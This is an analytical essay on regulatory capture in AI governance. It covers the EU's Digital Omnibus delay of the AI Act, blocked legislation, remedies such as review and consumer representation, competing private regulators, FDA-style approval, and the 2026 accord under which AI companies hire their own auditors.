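In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf worries about companies that want regulation. He describes capture as powerful organisations using regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves", and argues that AI safety has enormous potential for it. Longterm Wiki's summary of his article lists entrenched incumbents and unfair barriers to smaller developers among the likely harms. This is entry-barrier capture, which few of the experts interviewed in 2024 had raised.

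The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes a related point with the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory. The name refers to bans on selling alcohol, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported for profit. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Even if that is fair, the advocates' sincerity doesn't settle whether there is capture. Anyone alleging capture still has to identify who backed the rule for profit, show what they did to get it, and show that it harms the public.

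This step is easy to skip. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which warns against laws written for particular technologies, describes a Minnesota law of April 1901 that required licensed elevator operators in larger cities. It calls the law "surely satisfying" to the operators' union and cites a newspaper report of the union's plan to keep unlicensed people from running elevators. But the report dates from May 1902, more than a year after the law, so it is evidence that the union liked licensing, not that the union brought it about.

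Metcalf is warning about a risk, which takes less proof than an accusation, but the warning isn't evidence that a particular safety rule is captured. If a large AI company supports a testing requirement, for example, one would want to know whether the company drafted it, whether smaller firms could afford to comply, and how much danger it would remove. A rule that keeps out some competitors but does more good than harm would be weak capture at most.

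### The EU's Digital Omnibus

Europe has an actual law to examine, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. It imposes duties such as risk management and transparency on "high-risk" AI systems, including some that rank job applicants or help judges. Many of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the final law took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The law also banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people.

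Critics think industry influenced the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) goes through the Commission's proposals article by article, tracing what the two groups call Big Tech's "fingerprints". Eva Simon, writing for the European civil-liberties group Liberties, argues that the package would give Big Tech "exactly what it has been lobbying for".

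Anyone judging whether this is capture first has to say what the public interest required. A critic could use the AI Act itself as the standard, since elected legislators agreed on its protections and timetable. But the EU's legislators also approved the delay, so a critic who relies on democratic choice has to explain why the earlier choice should count for more. A critic who relies on welfare has to estimate the harm that the duties would have prevented during the delay. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quotes Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, an advocacy group, warning that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. His example identifies a harm, but not how common it would be or what preventing it would cost.

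Policy almost certainly moved towards what companies wanted. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay, but complained that the proposal failed to raise the computing threshold above which a model may count as posing "systemic risk". Some of the relief was also for smaller firms. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the proposal extended simplified rules on quality management from the smallest businesses to small and medium-sized ones. The ban on nudification apps is evidence against this shift, but a large developer could easily accept it in return for a delay it cared about more.

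Companies clearly acted to get the delay, but it is harder to tell how much their lobbying contributed to it. The Commission blamed slow implementation by member states and companies' need for time to adapt. HackerNoon's *EU's AI Omnibus Pivoting From Regulation to Active Deployment* cites a Reuters report that companies said they could not comply without clearer standards and guidance. Liberties attributes the delay to intense lobbying by Big Tech and by governments, including those of the United States, Denmark and Germany. The book's test requires only a plausible cause of an appreciable part of the shift, and industry lobbying meets that requirement even if the other causes were real.

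Unfinished standards are the best innocent explanation, because it makes little sense to enforce duties that firms don't yet know how to meet. But companies help write technical standards, and one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues in 2024 suggested that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies. If this were proven for the standards behind the AI Act, their delay would be evidence of capture, but a single anonymous suggestion falls well short of proof.

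Intent is the weakest part of the accusation. Companies certainly meant to get a delay, but they may have believed their own argument that the original timetable was unworkable. On a strict reading of the book, a critic would need evidence that they knew otherwise. Under the two-part definition of Wei and colleagues, the critic would only have to show that the delay was bad for the public.

If this is capture, it is corrosive and probably weak. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the proposal as changing timing and procedure but not the substance of the high-risk duties. Suppose, with invented figures, that the duties due in August 2026 would bring benefits of 30 a year at a cost of 10, or 200 net over ten years. A delay of sixteen months would lose about 27 and leave 173, so the capture would be weak. But suppose that without finished standards the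 duties would have brought benefits of only 5 a year during those months, at the same cost of 10. The delay would then have saved the public about 7, and there would be no capture. Repeated postponements would change this estimate, because the duties bring no benefits if they never take effect.

### Regulation that was never made

The AI Act was passed, but Wei and colleagues also count a lack of regulation as a possible outcome of capture, and it was among their interviewees' main fears. The distinction between strong and weak capture helps little in that case, because having no regulation is also the usual baseline for comparison.

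The book's formula shows the difficulty. If an AI law would bring benefits (B) of 500 at a cost (K) of 100, and companies persuade the legislature to drop it, the loss from capture (C) is the entire net benefit of 400, so B − K − C is zero. Capture is strong only if the result is below the threshold η, so with η at zero this case counts as weak. Yet an industry that takes 10 from a rule worth 5 has achieved strong capture. One could set η above zero, arguing that a useful law is still available, but then every blocked law that would have met the threshold becomes a case of strong capture, whether the public lost 400 or 4. A direct estimate of C, meaning how much good the missing law would have done, is more informative.

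Proving that lobbying was the cause is also harder, because the obstacles to policy change that help old rules survive in the United States also stop new ones from passing, with or without lobbying. A claim of capture is easiest to support when there is a draft bill, or an existing law that a higher authority has displaced. Birhane and colleagues, for instance, mention an American executive order that they describe as banning state-level AI regulation. If such an order does block a state law, that law can be compared with the result, much as state mortgage laws were in the book's banking example.

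Agenda-setting may leave no such trace. If companies persuade officials early on that a problem isn't worth regulating, nobody writes a bill, and there may be no draft or vote to examine. Experts raised agenda-setting more often than any other channel in 2024, yet it may be the one the book's test is least able to detect.

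## How to choose a remedy

Moss and Carpenter argue that the remedy should depend on how strong the capture is. If it is weak, meaning the regulation still does net good, they want reformers to repair the regulation, and to do so carefully, because the existing arrangements have already resisted capture to some degree. They consider removal justified only when capture is strong, meaning the regulation does net harm, and even then reformers can "either resolve the capture problem or remove the regulation".

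Some invented figures show why that choice matters. Suppose a regulation has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and capture takes away 50. The regulation leaves the public 10 worse off, so the capture is strong, and abolishing the regulation would bring the result to zero. But if a reform costing 5 could halve the loss from capture, the public would be 10 better off than with no regulation, so repair would be better than abolition. When capture is weak, repair can be a mistake. If capture takes only 25, the public still gains 15, and a reform that cost 10 and recovered 5 would reduce that gain to 10. So one needs to know how much of the loss a reform would recover, as well as whether the capture is strong or weak. The evidence on this is thin, and Moss and Carpenter describe research on preventing capture as at an early stage.

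### The book's preventive measures

Some measures give an agency someone to listen to besides the industry. Susan Webb Yackee concludes from her study of Department of Transportation rules that comments from state and local officials "may provide a foil to business interests". These officials answer to the public and have the resources to take part, which most citizens lack. Her wording is cautious, and Wallach's objection to her chapter applies here too, since a rule's moving away from what business wanted doesn't show that it improved.

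Daniel Schwarcz looks at consumer representation in insurance regulation. A single policyholder has too little at stake to study a proposed rule, but a government office or a recognised consumer group can do it for all policyholders. Schwarcz finds that this works only if the representatives have a common purpose and their organisations have both expertise and legitimacy.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar asks why the Department of Agriculture, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gained some independence from the industries they deal with, while the federal firearms bureau remained much less independent of gun dealers. The first three agencies had built their own scientific expertise, so they could check what companies told them. Cuéllar also stresses alliances with a wide range of interests, which give an agency other sources of information and protect it from pressure by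 any one group. The comparison covers only four agencies, and the politics of guns differs from the politics of food and medicine in many other ways.

James Kwak suggests countering cultural capture by appointing independent "devil's advocates" inside agencies to argue the contrary case. He also favours academic advisory boards, recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds, and negotiated rulemaking, in which competing interest groups bargain over a proposed rule. These ideas are sensible but can go wrong. Academics may depend on the industry too, as Zingales argues in the same book. And officials favoured negotiated rulemaking when the offshore drilling regulator developed the friendly style that critics later took for capture. Bargaining helps only if the industry's opponents take part and know enough to argue their side effectively.

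Two other measures check an agency's decisions from outside. Elizabeth Magill wants to expand court review, because federal judges have lifetime tenure and can strike down a rule that rests on weak logic or evidence. But courts act only after a decision, and only if someone with the legal right to sue does so. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz favour review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which assesses agencies' rules for the White House using cost-benefit analysis. They argue the office is hard to capture because it deals with every industry. They also want agencies to re-examine old rules, so a firm that won a rule through capture would have to keep paying to defend it.

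Both kinds of review can stop a rule, which can help an industry that wants fewer rules. A company that a new rule would hurt can usually sue, while people harmed by the lack of a rule find it harder to get a court to order one. Livermore and Revesz's proposal to review agencies' inaction is therefore their most useful one for corrosive capture. Reviewers would estimate what a missing rule would have been worth, and a claim about blocked AI laws needs that estimate.

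### When one remedy undoes another

Dividing power among several regulators is a popular remedy, but its value depends on the cause of the problem. Moss and Carpenter quote the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who argued in 1999 that separating regulators makes collusion with a firm harder. In an invented example, hiding a safety fault is worth 100 to a company, and an official would demand 60 to keep quiet. With one regulator, the company pays 60 and gains 40. If two regulators could each expose the fault, the company would have to pay 120, which is more than hiding it is worth.

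Splitting an agency in two works if regulators understand the industry and are tempted to ignore problems. In McCarty's model, even an honest regulator serves the public poorly because it lacks expertise and has to rely on the firm. If an agency has ten people who can evaluate an AI model, splitting it might leave five in each half, and both halves would need the company's help more than before. Moss and Carpenter warn that the two situations can look the same to a casual observer, although they call for very different responses. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether officials ignored the information or never had it.

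Restrictions on the revolving door between government and industry create a similar problem. They make it harder for a company to reward a friendly official with a job, but they also discourage the experts an agency needs most from working there. Scholars disagree about whom administrative procedure is supposed to protect. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast described it in 1987 as a way for elected lawmakers to keep agencies from giving in to outside groups. Steven Croley argued in 2008 that it makes agencies more independent of lawmakers, because public notice lets watchdog groups and the press follow what agencies are doing. Only Croley's version offers much protection if the industry exerts its influence through the legislature, as critics of offshore drilling might suspect.

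### What AI researchers have proposed

Wei and colleagues recommend a long list of measures for AI policy, which they call preliminary. About half of them come at least partly from the book.

| Measure | Source |
|---|---|
| Independent review of agencies' rules | The book (Livermore and Revesz) |
| Advisory boards and public advocates | The book (Cuéllar) and other legal scholarship |
| Limits on officials' later jobs; policymakers from varied backgrounds | The book (Kwak) |
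| Consumer programmes | The book (Schwarcz) |
| Academic careers, computing power and data that don't depend on industry | The book (Zingales) and research on AI |
| More technical capacity in government | Interviews and research on AI policy |
| Independent funding for think tanks and auditors | Interviews |
| Disclosure of lobbyists' meetings | Interviews |
| Duties on companies to report information | Other legal scholarship |

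Wei and colleagues call the need for technical capacity urgent. They don't credit this to the book, but Cuéllar and McCarty both argue for it there, and McCarty wants agencies to offer specialists training and careers that depend less on the industry. Who pays for the expertise also matters. Some experts told Wei and colleagues that companies fund technical staff in government. A former congressional staffer said that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That may be because those proposals were bad, but officials would find it easier to trust the advice if the industry hadn't paid for it.

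Most interviewees thought transparency rules would not be enough to curb industry influence, and many thought targeted measures against cultural capture were largely hopeless. Consumer representation might also be harder to arrange for AI than for insurance, because the consumer representatives Schwarcz describes need a common purpose and the interviewees disagreed about the goals of regulating AI.

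They did support giving civil society more access to policymaking, including through notice and comment. Tran and colleagues' study of comments on AI gives some support to Yackee's hope that public officials can counterbalance business. For comments of equal length, government bodies cited about twice as many sources as businesses did, and more than five times as many research articles. However, the results don't separate state and local officials from other government bodies, and citing more sources doesn't necessarily make an argument better.

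Access to notice and comment is also less equal than it looks. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments and set aside 10,452 because they were under two pages long. Individuals had sent about four-fifths of the comments set aside. Tran and colleagues also cite a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Earlier research by Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Notice and comment lets other groups put evidence on the record, where a court or a journalist can use it later, but an agency can acknowledge the evidence and still do what it had planned.

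### Competing private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that a government commission license several private organisations to write safety standards for AI developers and audit the developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could revoke an organisation's licence for negligence, such as ignoring violations.

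Ball cites "Preventing Regulatory Capture" to argue that capture needn't involve corruption and often arises through ordinary contact between regulators and firms. Kwak's chapter supports this, although the editors would also require evidence of intent. This doesn't show that a central regulator is the wrong choice, because private auditors would have such contact with AI companies too, and Ball accepts that such risks affect any form of regulation. The editors would advise strengthening an agency at risk of weak capture with measures like those above.

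His other arguments don't depend on the book, and some are stronger. He points out that Congress has underfunded the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support the controls. A new AI agency might fare no better. He worries less about AI companies than about lawyers, doctors, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens, since they could lobby a single regulator to slow it down. This fear is reasonable, but if these groups are that powerful, they would also make it harder for AI companies to control the agency. Livermore and Revesz similarly argue that a body dealing with many industries is hard for any one of them to capture.

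Ball's market of private regulators does not offer the protection that Laffont and Martimort described, which depends on a firm facing several regulators at once and having to win over all of them. A company in Ball's market picks one regulator and can switch, so it needs to find only one that is lenient.

Ball foresees this "race to the bottom". If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every company that the body had certified would lose its legal protection, so companies should avoid a body known to be lax. This works only if companies believe the commission would act. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient body saves a company $10 million a year, that there is a 2% chance each year of a disaster exposing the leniency, and that losing legal protection would cost the company $1 billion. If revocation is certain to follow a disaster, the expected loss is $20 million a year,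 and the company should choose a stricter body. If the company sees only a one-in-four chance of revocation, the expected loss falls to $5 million a year, less than the lenient body saves it. The commission might well hesitate if most of the industry had signed up with the same body, because it would have to punish them all.

The private bodies would probably recruit from AI companies, and Ball acknowledges that some recruits would have a financial stake in those companies. He suggests requiring them to sell their holdings, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the share of staff with industry experience. It is less clear how the commission would recognise negligence, since Ball doubts that government can maintain the technical skill this would take. He also says the Frontier Model Forum already acts as a neutral go-between when AI companies share information, but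 AI companies founded it.

If companies captured one of these bodies, injured people would have lost the right to sue over many kinds of misuse and gained little supervision in return. The public could then be worse off than under the present legal system, without the body, which would make this strong capture.

### Approval before release

Others have proposed giving government more power by requiring advanced AI models to be approved by an agency modelled on the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether this could work. Carpenter co-edited the book on capture, and Ezell worked with Wei on the interview study. Under approval regulation, as they define it, the regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. This could make an agency less dependent on what a company chooses to reveal, because the company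 has to produce evidence to get approval. Companies that expect to need more approvals later also have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug model suits AI if regulators simply copy it. A drug is a specific molecule, but others can modify an AI model after its release and change its dangers, so it is hard to say when it has become a new product. Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are, but some of AI's worst harms may be ones nobody has thought to test for. Supervision is also expensive. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers faced no comparable supervision when Carpenter and Ezell were writing. Even the FDA struggles to follow up on drugs it has approved. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies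 had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

Carpenter and Ezell present these as problems that better testing and experience with other rules might reduce. Part of their analysis also bears on capture, though their summary doesn't list it among the main areas of poor fit. They suggest that approval regulation may be more practical in an industry with a few large firms, which are easier to watch and can afford the tests. Those firms would also gain most from keeping smaller competitors out. Anyone designing such a system would need to check whether each required test reduces danger enough to justify the competitors it excludes.

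### Auditors hired by the companies

The White House has chosen a lighter approach, which raises the question of independence. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord on AI. Gold and Talcott (2026) wrote in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the accord raised questions about enforcement. In December the companies agreed to dates for carrying it out. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is also to have minimum internal controls in place and to aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for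 finishing their work.

Each company is to hire its own auditor, so it presumably chooses the auditor and, unless someone else steps in, pays it too. The published commitments don't specify who may dismiss an auditor, or whether the auditor may publish findings the company dislikes. An auditor who hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody at the company asks for it. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also observed that AI auditors attend and speak at some of the same events as the companies. Kwak thinks regulators come to share an industry's outlook through this kind of contact.

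Changing who pays auditors would help, but it wouldn't be enough. AI companies could pay into a common fund, so that no auditor depended on a single client. But Carpenter takes seriously the worry about the FDA's reliance on industry fees, even though drug companies can't take their applications to a rival agency. An AI company that can choose its auditor has more leverage over that auditor than a drug company has over the FDA.

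Taking the auditor's hiring and dismissal away from the company's managers would therefore help more. The independent board committee could do both, as American law already requires for the auditors of listed companies' accounts. Those directors still work for the company, so a stronger version would let a government body reject the choice of auditor and require the company to publicly explain any dismissal.
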